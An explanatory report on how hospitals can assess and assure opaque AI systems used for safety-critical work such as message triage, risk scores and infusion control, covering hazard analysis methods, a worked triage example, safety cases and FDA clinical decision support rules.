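# Entrusting safety-critical hospital work to an AI system that is not well understood

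## What hospitals hand to AI systems, and why these are hard to vouch for

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict which patients are about to get worse, look for disease in scans, write up consultations, and sort messages and referrals by urgency. Some of this work is clerical, and some is safety-critical, meaning that an error or delay can seriously injure or kill a patient. The two are easy to confuse because much the same software can file invoices, where a mistake costs the hospital money, and messages about chest pain, where a mistake can kill a patient.

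Before a hospital gives a safety-critical task to a machine, someone has to vouch for the machine. With most equipment, that person can use the design to explain why it will work. Many AI systems are opaque, meaning that nobody outside the company that sells them, and sometimes nobody at all, can explain how they produce their outputs. The hospital then needs some other reason to trust the system, and it has to decide how strong that reason must be.

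### Risk scores, image classifiers and language models

A risk score is a number, computed from a patient's record, that estimates the chance of an event such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software takes in items that the record already holds: age, pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results, diagnoses. In the simplest design it multiplies each item by a weight, adds up the products, and turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

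p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are the patient's values, and the b's are weights that the makers find by fitting the formula to past patients with known outcomes. The hospital picks a threshold, and the software raises an alert whenever p goes above it. Anyone with the weights could redo the calculation by hand, but the hospital often doesn't have them, and sometimes it doesn't have the full list of inputs either. Other scores replace the formula with hundreds of decision trees or a neural network, which are hard to work through by hand.

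An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of brightness values and gives a score for each finding on its list, such as 0.83 for a collapsed lung. It computes these scores with a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions with millions of adjustable weights. The makers run labelled pictures through the network and, after each batch, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, without ever specifying what a collapsed lung looks like. Nobody knows what the finished network responds to. It may be the edge of the lung, the drain that a doctor put into the chest after diagnosing the collapse, or the lettering that one hospital's scanner prints in the corner. Any of these could give good results on the makers' own pictures, but a classifier that relies on the drain could miss a collapsed lung in the patients who need it most, those who arrive without a drain.

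A language model is a neural network that is trained on text and responds with text. Its input might be a page of instructions, a patient's message and an extract from the record. The model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves chance, so the same message can get two different answers. More is unknown about a language model than about a classifier. Sellers seldom publish the full training text, and patients can write anything, so the range of possible inputs is unlimited. When a user asks the model for its reasons, it generates the reply by the same word-by-word procedure, and the reply may not describe the computation behind the first answer.

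An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can take actions as well as answer. The model writes some of its text as commands, such as one to move an appointment. A program carries out each command and returns the result to the model, which then continues. A mistake in the model's text can therefore cause a clinic visit to be cancelled. The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes ten steps without a mistake only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904).

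Sellers bundle several AI systems into one product. In October 2026 Surgy Health, a software company in Bengaluru, announced a hospital record system with a built-in AI agent. The company says the agent cannot order tests, sign results, or triage or discharge patients. But the product's emergency module suggests how urgent each arrival is and raises sepsis protocols. A hospital that bought the product would have to vouch for each system in it.

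### Secret formulas and networks that nobody can explain

Opacity has two causes, which call for different remedies. One is that the seller keeps the formula secret. In that case somebody knows how the score works, and the hospital can negotiate for the weights or a regulator can demand them. Disclosure solves the problem, at least when the formula is short enough to read.

The makers of a large neural network cannot fully explain how it works, even though they have every weight. For any patient, they can print out the model's internal state, the numbers it computes between its input and its output, but they cannot say what most of those numbers mean. Interpretability researchers have so far been able to work out the meaning of only some of them. A complete copy of the network would therefore give the hospital millions or billions of numbers without an explanation of what they represent.

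When a hospital rents a commercial language model over the internet, the model's workings are usually secret, and the seller usually can't explain them either. "Proprietary" is therefore a poor answer in a sales meeting, because a seller who says it may be withholding a formula that a statistician could check in an afternoon, or may have no explanation to disclose.

A conventional infusion pump, the bedside device that pushes a drug into a vein at a set rate, is a useful contrast to an AI system. It has a motor, a drive, a pressure sensor, a battery, an alarm and a short program. An engineer can go through these one at a time and list their failure modes, which are the particular ways each could go wrong, with the trigger and the effect on the patient. If the line kinks and the drug stops flowing, the pressure sensor triggers an alarm. To guard against a nurse typing 10 instead of 1.0, the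 program refuses rates above a limit. The list is never quite complete, because people keep misusing the keypad in new ways, but engineers can work out most of it from the design drawings and test each safeguard.

Sujan, White and colleagues (2022), in *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, described three versions of an insulin pump to the people they interviewed. All three give insulin to a 68-year-old diabetic man or woman with sepsis in intensive care. With the manual version, a nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand, programs the pump, and adjusts the rate as the protocol directs. With the automated version, the checks are done by barcode and the pump programs itself. The autonomous version measures blood sugar continuously, works out a protocol for the individual patient, and adjusts the rate in anticipation of the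 patient's needs, within preset limits.

One of the hospital's education staff asked what happens if the plan was one or two millilitres an hour, the pump has already gone up to four, and the patient's blood sugar is still 25 after 15 minutes. Does the pump go to six, eight or twelve, and when does it raise an alarm? The same person listed other things that could affect blood sugar: steroids, adrenaline, a feed that staff start or stop, and other drugs made up in a sugar solution. A hard limit on the rate is a good safeguard because it caps the damage from an overdose whatever the software does. But within that limit, an engineer can't tell from a drawing which combinations of circumstances lead to a wrong dose. If a neural network sets the rate, the dose can be wrong even when every part of the network works exactly as built.

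### How far hospitals had gone by late 2026

Agents were common in hospital offices and rare in clinical work. Intermountain Health, which runs 33 hospitals from Salt Lake City, told the trade magazine Becker's Hospital Review in early 2026 that one of its agents sorts every incoming report of a computer fault. The agent handled more than 150,000 reports in five months and has saved an estimated 20,000 staff hours. Another AI service resolved about 35,000 staff enquiries to the personnel department. In the call centre, agents cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments. These are Intermountain's own numbers, and none of them measures harm to patients. Cancelling an appointment is clerical work, but it can harm a patient who needs care soon.

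Other large American health systems set about the same limits. Eric Shelley, a vice president of information services at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, told the magazine that in high-stakes clinical work "we're still in the first inning", and that the early successes had come where some error is tolerable. Mass General Brigham, in Massachusetts, had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. HonorHealth, in Arizona, had gone a little further, using agents to follow up discharged patients and to handle testing before surgery, but had not yet extended them beyond those departments. In October, *The AI tools health systems still won’t deploy* (Bruce, 2026) reported that technology chiefs, including Mass General Brigham's, were still ruling out some uses.

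Language models that only draft text or answer questions have spread faster. Banner Health gave a chatbot to more than 55,000 employees in late 2025, and a Microsoft tool that listens to consultations has drafted more than a million clinical notes at Stanford Health Care, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Which AI companies health systems are betting on* (2026). At Northwestern, radiologists review reports drafted by an AI tool. Some hospitals have paused or limited such tools after inaccurate information or unhelpful replies to patients, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account relayed in Becker's Hospital Review's *27% of health systems pay for commercial AI licenses*.

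Surveys give only a rough idea of how widely health care providers use AI agents. Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare’s agentic AI readiness* summarises research from January 2026 by Microsoft and the Health Management Academy, in which 43% of American health executives were piloting or testing agents and 3% had them in live workflows. In November, Black Book Research's *Healthcare Leaders Identify Priorities for Agentic AI Adoption in 2027-2028* (2026) put the share with at least one live agent workflow at 52.7%. Use has probably grown, but these two surveys cannot show by how much. Black Book hand-picked its panel of 182 operators, included medical groups and health plans as well as hospitals, and warns that its figures are not national rates. IANS's *Indian healthcare providers scale AI pilots into practice* (2026) covers a report by Bain & Company and HealthQuad, which found that most providers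 in India were still in controlled testing and that only operational uses had reached real scale.

UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026), based on a survey of just over two dozen health system leaders, found that 92% of organisations evaluate outside AI tools before deploying them, but only 44% have a dedicated platform or environment for this. Their methods range from formal protocols to quite informal trials.

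SuperHealth, which runs a multi-specialty hospital in Bengaluru, makes the boldest claim. In PTI's *Superhealth deploys agentic AI system to manage hospital operations* (February 2026), its founder, Varun Dubey, describes SuperOS as an agent-based system "built to actually run a hospital", covering clinical decisions, laboratory work, operating-theatre assignments, automatic prescriptions and discharge. BioSpectrum India's *Superhealth unveils world’s first agentic AI operating system for healthcare* (2026) adds the monitoring of admitted patients, stock control and discharge summaries. Both reports give the company's account, and neither cites an independent evaluation. They also describe SuperOS as assisting doctors, which implies much less delegation than running a hospital. A second hospital would most want to know how many of the system's decisions take effect before a doctor approves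 them, but neither report provides this information.

Storyboard18's *MS Dhoni backs Superhealth as it launches AI-led zero wait-time hospital* (2025) reports that SuperOS turns doctors' voice notes into prescriptions with "more than 95% accuracy", but it is unclear what was measured. An accuracy of 95% would mean an average of one error in a twenty-word prescription if measured by word, or one wrong prescription in twenty if measured by prescription. The figure also doesn't distinguish minor errors, such as a misspelt street name, from dangerous ones, such as a tenfold overdose.

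Work labelled administrative can also be safety-critical. Scale AI's *Introducing Scale for Hospital Operations* (16 November 2026) presents five hospital agents. One triages referrals by clinical urgency, matches each to a slot and can rearrange existing schedules to fit in urgent patients. Scale AI says hospitals need proof of reliable performance before they deploy an agent, and it describes tests it has built for this purpose, but the announcement gives no figure for how often this agent classifies an urgent referral as routine.

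### Why people trust these systems, and why they do not

Sujan and colleagues interviewed 26 people between May and November 2019: four former intensive-care patients and 13 staff of one English hospital, five technology developers, and four people from regulation, certification and standards bodies. The sample is small, the autonomous pump was hypothetical, and the interviews predate the language models now in hospitals. The interviews are useful for understanding the reasons behind people's opinions, but they cannot show how common those opinions are.

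The four patients trusted the technology largely because they trusted the institution using it. One said that people accept a change because the doctors, the nurses and the National Health Service have said it is all right. Others assumed that a technology in use must be safe. They were trusting that somebody in the hospital had already checked it, so their trust is not further evidence of safety, and it gives the hospital much more responsibility. The patients were worried about loneliness, because they all valued the company of nurses and a machine that needs less attention gives staff fewer reasons to come to the bed.

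Staff who saw a case for the pump said that machines do not get tired or distracted, or make mistakes in dose calculations. This is a serious argument because medication errors are common. Sujan and colleagues cite studies that estimate 237 million a year in the health service and find that errors in giving a drug are five times as likely for intravenous doses as for others. But one nurse said that she can sometimes tell from looking at a patient that the day will end badly, even when the recorded numbers don't show it. She also doubted that the pump would save much time, since adjusting one takes her seconds and she assesses the patient while she does it. Automating the task might remove that chance to assess the patient. Colleagues feared that staff would stop questioning the pump, or would lose the skills to take over when it failed. Another nurse wanted to know who would answer to the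 coroner if a patient died because the pump had not warned her.

Developers worried that people would distrust AI because it was unfamiliar, or because of films. One argued that AI should go through the same design process, meet the same standard of evidence and face the same independent review as any other device. This argument has some merit, since doctors prescribe drugs on the strength of trials even when nobody fully understands how they work. But unlike a tablet, an AI system can change overnight after its trial if its software is updated, and several interviewees recognised that difficulty. Some suggested locking the algorithm and releasing new versions only after testing, though this could delay the repair of a fault in the locked version.

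The people from regulation and standards looked for a competent developer and specific details. One wanted to know how the developer had cleaned the training data, what biases the data contained, how often the system raises false alarms or misses true cases, and what the consequences of each kind of error are.

Later, larger surveys found that the public's acceptance of AI depends heavily on human review. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey that asked 3,488 American adults about eight tasks. For scheduling an appointment, 29% were open to AI acting alone and another 44% if a human did a final review. For making a diagnosis, the figures were 3% and 47%, and 41% did not want AI to do it at all. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports West Health-Gallup polls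 in which 56% of patients would accept AI decisions on diagnosis or treatment if their doctor could overrule them, and 9% would accept them without a doctor's review. In the matching poll of clinicians, who would do the reviewing, 89% had used AI at work in the past year but only 20% had had any formal training in it.

### A worked example: 400 messages a day

The regulator's questions about false alarms and missed cases have exact forms, and an invented hospital serves to show them. It receives 400 patient messages a day, of which 8 (2%) need same-day care. An AI system sorts them into "urgent" and "routine". It catches 95% of the urgent messages and wrongly flags 10% of the others. On an average day:

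| | Needs same-day care | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged "urgent" | 7.6 | 39.2 | 46.8 |
| Marked "routine" | 0.4 | 352.8 | 353.2 |
| Total | 8 | 392 | 400 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 7.6 of 8, or 95%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 352.8 of 392, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 7.6 of 46.8, or about 16%. Despite the high sensitivity and specificity, about five in six of the flagged messages the nurse opens are false alarms.

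Most of the flags are false because urgent messages are rare, not because the system is faulty. Even a small error rate on the 392 non-urgent messages produces more false flags than there are urgent messages. If 80 of the 400 messages were urgent, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 76 true flags and 32 false ones, a positive predictive value of about 70%. A supplier who tested the system on that mix could truthfully report 70%, and the invented hospital would still get 16%.

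Accuracy, the share of all messages sorted correctly, is even more misleading. The invented system scores 90.1%, but a system that marked every message "routine" would score 98% and miss every urgent patient.

Suppliers often quote the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The invented system has only two possible outputs. If we pair an urgent message with a non-urgent one, the urgent message ranks higher in 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of pairs and the two tie in another 14%, which gives a high AUROC of 0.925. This figure stays the same however rare urgent messages are, so it does not reflect the 39 false flags.

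The most worrying figure in the table is the 0.4 in the lower row, which means the system leaves two urgent messages among the routine ones every five days, or about 146 a year. The average does not show whether those 146 are scattered at random or are mostly of one kind, such as messages from patients who play down their symptoms or write in a second language. If they are mostly of one kind, the system has a failure mode that the 95% sensitivity does not reveal.

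## Stating the task, the ways it could harm patients and the claim to be proved

The invented system marks 146 urgent messages "routine" each year, and how much harm this does depends on what happens to routine messages. If a nurse reads them all by mid-afternoon, most of the 146 patients still get same-day care, but if nobody opens them for two days, some may die. The hospital therefore can't judge the software by its error rates alone. It also has to write down the job it is handing over, work out how that job could go wrong, and state a claim about safety that evidence could prove false.

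### What the system may do, and with how much authority

The task description should be narrow enough for a stranger to tell whether a use falls inside it. "Use AI to manage the inbox" is too vague. The invented hospital might write that the software reads new messages from adult patients, in English, along with the patient's age and diagnoses, and places each message in an urgent or a routine queue. It does not reply to patients, close messages or interpret photographs. Each limit excludes a use that nobody has tested, such as sorting a parent's message about a baby or interpreting a picture of a rash sent with the words "is this ok?"

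The description must also state how much authority the system has. A system that only advises shows its label beside each message, and the nurses still read the messages in order of arrival. A system that sorts the messages determines which ones the nurses read first. A system that acts after confirmation might propose an appointment and book it once a nurse agrees. A system that acts alone books the appointment, and staff find out afterwards or not at all.

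An AI system's authority tends to grow without anyone deciding that it should. Once nurses get into the habit of opening flagged messages first, a label meant as advice determines the order in which messages are read. A nurse who has to confirm 200 proposals a day may stop reading them, and the system is then in effect acting without review. When the hospital states the task, it should describe what staff will really do on a busy afternoon.

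The hospital could also limit the software's authority by direction, letting it move a message up the queue but never delay one beyond the current deadline. Wrongly labelling a message "urgent" would then waste a few minutes, and wrongly labelling one "routine" would leave the patient not much worse off than without the software.

### Why the order of a queue is a medical matter

Sorting messages is safety-critical because the order of the queue determines who waits, and patients with strokes or heart attacks can die waiting.

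Suppose all 400 messages are waiting when the invented hospital's day begins, and the nurses together handle one a minute. If they take the messages in order of arrival, the average wait is 200 minutes. If they take the 47 flagged messages first, an urgent patient whose message the software flagged waits about 23 minutes on average, while one whose message it missed waits about 224.

So far, the software does more good than harm. On an average day, 7.6 urgent patients get attention almost three hours sooner, and the 0.4 whom the software misses wait 24 minutes longer. But a manager may notice that 88% of messages are "routine", move some of the nurses to other work, and allow two days for a routine reply. A missed patient could then wait two days, even though the software is as accurate as before. The safety analysis should therefore cover decisions about staffing and reply times as well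 as the software.

### Going through the process step by step

Hospitals usually look for hazards with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from the aerospace and car industries. A team that includes every profession involved draws the process as a chain of steps. For each step, the team writes down what could go wrong, why, and what would happen to the patient. Using the worksheet in the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *QI Essentials Toolkit*, the team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how likely it is, how likely staff are to detect it, and how severe its effect would be. The team multiplies the three scores and deals first with the failures that have the highest products.

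In the hypothetical hospital, a patient writes a message, the website passes it on, the software labels it, it appears in a queue, and a nurse reads it and acts. The team can list from experience how most of these steps might fail, but it can't do this for the labelling step, because nobody can list the ways a language model might arrive at a wrong label.

The team can still ask what would happen if the label were wrong. *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (Jia, 2021) describes a method that gives a team a fixed list of deviations to consider: an output is missing, appears when it should not, comes early or late, or has the wrong value. The method works on an opaque system because it considers only the system's outputs. Jia applied it to a system that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. One hazard was a sudden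 change in dose. Jia turned the hazards into safety requirements, modified the model, and compared its largest dose changes with those of the original model and of clinicians.

An FMEA includes only the failures that the team thinks of. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) tested the method at two English teaching hospitals, where two teams had analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. It compared the teams' lists with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the kind of failure involved in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem, which neither team had listed. Twenty-two incidents is a small number, and staff don't report everything, but it is worrying that both teams overlooked something so ordinary. A team analysing an AI system may make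 the same mistake by thinking hard about strange wrong answers and forgetting that a message might get no label at all.

Shebl and colleagues also object to multiplying the scores, which are only rankings. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. Suppose a missed heart attack gets 10 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 9 for difficulty of detection, while a misspelt name gets 2, 10 and 9. Both products are 180, but the missed heart attack should clearly take priority. It's safer to look at every failure that could kill, whatever its product.

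### When every part works as designed

Car ferries on the coast of Washington State once came to a standstill because rental cars on board had disabled themselves. The rental company had fitted them with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, and the ferry's motion triggered it. Leveson and Thomas (2018) use this story in the *STPA Handbook* to explain why checking parts one at a time is not enough, since the device and the ferry both worked as intended.

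Their method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts from the losses that the people involved refuse to accept, such as a patient's death. The team then names the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. For the invented hospital, one hazard is that a patient who needs same-day care has not reached a clinician by the end of the day. This wording leaves out the software because "the model mislabels a message" would be only one cause, and starting from it would draw attention away from the others. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint that the hospital must enforce: every such patient reaches a clinician that day.

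Next, the team draws a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller gets back. The manager sets the nurses' hours, the software orders the queue, and the nurse decides what to do for the patient. Leveson and Thomas note that the diagram alone can expose flaws, such as a controller without the feedback it needs. In the invented hospital, a missed patient might go by ambulance to another hospital. Neither the nurse nor the manager would hear of it, and both would keep believing that the sorting works.

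The team then examines every control action. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out the ways in which one can be unsafe, and they apply easily to the "urgent" label:

- The software doesn't apply the label to a message about chest pain.
- It applies the label to so many harmless messages that nurses reach the real emergencies late.
- It applies the label after the last nurse has gone home.
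- It removes the label too soon, because the patient has added "thanks, bye" and the software has relabelled the whole conversation.

Finally, the team works out how each of these could happen. Suppose the software correctly marks a message urgent at 5:50 p.m. The nurses finish at six, as scheduled, before they reach it, because other urgent messages are ahead of it. The night team's contract covers only telephone calls, so the message stays unread until morning. An FMEA team that examined each step separately might find no fault in any of them.

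Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more, with less effort. But they promote the method, and finding more scenarios does not prove that fewer patients come to harm. Some outside support comes from Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a machine-learning system that monitors drug prescriptions and found hazards that nobody had recognised, arising from the system's place among people and institutions (cited in Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*). *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* includes misleading explanations and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence) among the possible causes of unsafe actions.

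A hospital can do this with its own staff, without a safety consultancy. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* describes an analysis by four physicists, a physics resident and two dosimetrists, who plan radiation doses. They began before their clinic had treated anyone with the new machine and continued through its first year, so they could correct the analysis as they learned how people used it. The invented hospital could sensibly do FMEA first, since most staff will find it easier, and then STPA on the same process.

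### The SAM project on infusion pumps

Sujan and colleagues' interviews about insulin pumps were part of a larger project, which the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* summarises. The project's researchers wanted to know what assurance patients, staff and regulators need about automated infusions in intensive care, and whether existing methods can provide it. They worked with four scenarios at different levels of automation.

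The project examined the clinical system around the pump more than the pump itself, using three methods of analysis. It used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method to map how people carry out each activity in practice and how ordinary variation in one activity affects the others. It used the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach to predict the slips a person might make at each step of a task. The third method was SMART, an approach to safety analysis from NHS Digital, which was then the technology body of England's health service.

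The most useful of its recommendations for a hospital is to carry out hazard analysis on the whole clinical pathway. For the invented hospital, the pathway begins when a patient decides to write instead of telephoning, and ends when somebody treats the patient. An analysis that begins when the software receives the message would overlook the patient who wrote only because the telephone line was engaged. The project also recommended that:

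- developers consider the effect on the relationship between patient and clinician, and design for handover between clinician and machine
- hospitals train clinicians in the limits of AI, keep up their core skills, and consider new specialist roles in AI
- regulators promote existing good practice and bring the rules for AI in healthcare into one framework.

These recommendations rest on scenarios and interviews, though the advice on skills matches a fear that staff had raised themselves.

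### Four lines of a hazard log

The findings go into a hazard log, a running record of the ways a system could harm patients, with the cause, severity and safeguard for each. English suppliers and hospitals have a legal duty to keep one for health software. The invented hospital's log might begin like this:

| Hazard | Possible cause | Severity | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed emergency: a patient having a heart attack is in the routine queue | The patient plays it down: "bit of indigestion, sorry to bother you" | Death | Nurses read every routine message the same day. A fixed list of phrases sends a message to the urgent queue whatever the software's label |
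| Swamped urgent queue: real emergencies wait behind false alarms | After an update, the software wrongly flags 40% of non-urgent messages instead of 10% | Death or serious injury | A manager gets an alert at 70 flags in a day and can restore the earlier version |
| Outage: new messages are in no queue at all | The supplier's server stops while the website still accepts messages | Death | An automatic test message every five minutes. If it fails, staff read all messages in order of arrival |
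| Lost urgency: a message leaves the urgent queue unread | The patient adds a polite reply and the software relabels the conversation | Death | Only a nurse can lower a message's urgency |

The lines affect one another. If false flags rise to 40%, the urgent queue grows from 47 messages to 164, and the average wait for a flagged emergency rises from 23 minutes to 82. The nurses then have less time for the routine queue, which weakens the safeguard against a missed emergency. The phrase list also has an obvious gap, since a patient might write "like an elephant sitting on me", which contains none of the words a doctor would put on the list.

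### Compared with what, and how much harm is tolerable

Every way of sorting messages makes errors, so the hospital needs something to compare the software with. The natural choice is present practice, though hospitals may never have measured its error rate. That rate can determine whether the software would be an improvement. If the invented hospital's nurses now recognise 90% of urgent messages, they miss 292 a year, and the software would halve that to 146. If they now recognise 98%, they miss about 58, and relying on the software would raise that to 146, about two and a half times as many.

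To find out which is true, clinicians can re-read a random sample of old messages without seeing what the nurses decided. The sample has to be large, because a thousand messages would contain only about 20 urgent ones. Nurses who recognise 90% of urgent messages would miss two on average, while nurses who recognise 98% would miss fewer than one. With 10,000 messages, the expected misses are 20 and 4, a difference the hospital could detect.

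The software may also shift risk onto one group of patients, even if it and the nurses miss the same number overall. The nurses' misses might be scattered, for example, while the software's fall mostly on people writing in a second language. The hospital should therefore compare misses group by group. It should also consider cheaper alternatives, such as another nurse or a prominent notice telling people with chest pain to call an ambulance.

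"No worse than now" is too weak a standard if present practice is bad. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that the human or automated systems used as baselines were often never formally certified. So the hospital also needs an upper limit on harm. Bloomfield and Rushby describe risk as severity multiplied by frequency, so for harm of a given severity, such as death or serious injury, limiting the frequency limits the risk.

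Suppose that one in ten missed patients comes to serious harm if nobody reads the message that day. Without any check, the 146 misses would seriously harm about 15 people a year. If the hospital will tolerate at most one, the nurses can miss only 10 of the 146 messages. They would have to catch the other 136, or 93%, which gives the hospital a figure to test in place of the general assurance that "a human will review the output".

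Clinicians, patients and the hospital's board should agree on the ceiling before anybody sees the test results, because afterwards it is too tempting to set it at whatever level the software achieved.

### The safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. It contains a claim that is either true or false, evidence such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. People tend to leave out the argument. For example, a supplier might present an AUROC of 0.925 and conclude that the product is safe. A good safety case also includes defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail.

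The invented hospital's main claim could be that a named version of the software, with nurses reading every message the same day, will lead to no more than one case of serious harm a year and will miss no more urgent patients than present practice. It might divide the claim as follows:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the software flags at least 95% of urgent messages in every large group of patients | Tests on the hospital's own past messages | The clinicians who labelled the test messages overlooked the same veiled descriptions as the software |
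| Rare failures: no uncommon but deadly kind of message regularly ends up in the routine queue | Messages written to provoke errors, then months of live data | The testers tried only the failures they could imagine |
| Human checking: nurses catch at least 93% of the urgent messages that the software misses | Urgent messages planted in the routine queue | The planted messages were easier to recognise than real misses |
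| Fallback: within ten minutes of an outage, staff are reading messages in order of arrival | Unannounced drills | The drills all took place on quiet mornings |
| Monitoring: staff notice within a month if the software's sensitivity falls to 90% | Re-reading 100 routine messages a week | The sample is too small |

Some defeaters succeed before anyone runs a test. For example, if sensitivity fell to 90%, about one routine message in 440 would be urgent, so a weekly sample of 100 would find a missed patient only about once a month, and staff could not tell that from bad luck. The monitoring plan needs a larger sample or a different signal, such as routine-queue patients who arrive at the emergency department within two days. The hospital cannot rely on the computer department to notice the problem either. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) explain in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps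 and ML Production* that a model's performance can decline while the usual measures of processor and memory use look normal.

The defeater about planted messages is the most dangerous. The 93% target assumes that nurses will recognise the messages that the software missed, but a patient who writes "probably nothing" may mislead both the software and the nurses. If nurses catch only 70% of the messages the software missed, 44 patients a year get past both checks and about four come to serious harm, even if the nurses did very well on the planted messages.

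Bloomfield and Rushby would make the argument depend as little as possible on the AI itself. They think nobody can yet understand such systems well enough to assure them directly, so they recommend surrounding them with simpler guards that people do understand. The same-day reading and the phrase list are such guards. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that many guards need AI to perceive what is going on. The invented hospital has a mild version of this difficulty, because checking for fixed phrases doesn't reveal what a metaphor means.

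AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from a research programme at the University of York, provides a structure for the part of the safety case that concerns the model. It has six stages:

1. Define the model's role in the wider system and the safety requirements that fall on it.
2. Turn these into requirements that somebody can measure, such as 95% sensitivity in each group of patients.
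3. Justify the data used for training and testing.
4. Justify how the developers built and trained the model.
5. Test the model against its requirements on data that the developers did not use for training.
6. Show that it remains safe once connected to the hospital's software, staff and routines.

Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. A hospital that builds its own risk score can complete all six stages. A hospital that rents a language model will struggle with the stages covering the training data and the building of the model, since the supplier may disclose neither. The hospital should then state in the safety case that this evidence is missing, and rely more on local testing and guards. Lee and colleagues add that suppliers may update a rented model without the hospital's control. Naming the version in the main claim helps, because after an update the claim no longer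 covers the software in use.

### Do safety cases only persuade their writers?

Critics such as Leveson say that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. A team whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. The document may also grow so long that nobody reads it.

In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it had missed serious dangers. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft type was safe because it had been in service for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. A hospital's managers are similarly inclined to assume that their software is safe once they have paid for it and announced it to the local press.

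Defenders of safety cases can rightly reply that a hospital without one still believes the software is safe for some reason, and that nobody can find the mistake in that reason if it isn't written down. But this supports only a safety case that someone is trying to break. The hospital should give the job of finding defeaters to people who did not choose the software and who have the power to stop it. These reviewers should record which defeaters succeeded and what changed as a result. If every objection fails, it is more likely that the reviewers were timid than that the software is perfect.

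Even this is only a partial remedy, because reviewers can write weak objections and then rebut them. Before approving the software, the board can ask which result would have led the hospital to reject it. If nobody can name one, the safety case did not affect the decision.

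## What a regulator's clearance and a supplier's evidence establish

Some of the evidence in the invented hospital's safety case will be the supplier's own test results and, if there is one, a regulator's permission to sell the product. Such permission is useful evidence because it means that officials read the supplier's evidence and judged it adequate for the use on the label. But they did not test the software on this hospital's patients or check how many nurses are on each shift. Regulators also never review a good deal of the software that hospitals use to decide which patients wait.

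### What counts as a medical device in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Software is generally a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, but in 2016 Congress took some kinds of software out of that definition. One is software for the administrative support of a health care facility, which, according to FDA's *Is the Software Function Intended For Administrative Support*, includes billing, appointment schedules and admissions. Another is some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a professional decide what to do for a patient. To fall outside the definition, decision support must meet all four conditions in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

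- It does not analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient, and does not replace or direct the professional's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

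A maker can decide for itself that its product meets these conditions and start selling, without asking FDA to confirm it.

FDA issued the current guidance on 29 January 2026, to correct a slip in a version from 6 January. The earlier January version had made the real change. As Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains, critics had complained that FDA's 2022 guidance imposed conditions with no clear basis in the law. FDA has now relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. The guidance is not binding, but its paired examples give a good idea of where FDA draws the line:

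| FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | FDA will oversee it as a device |
|---|---|
| Recommends either conservative treatment or a spinal surgeon for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
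| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the scan itself |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

In three of these pairs, the difference is mainly urgency. FDA reasons that a professional who has to act at once is unlikely to have time to check the basis of a recommendation. Software that searches records for signs of sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm is therefore a device.

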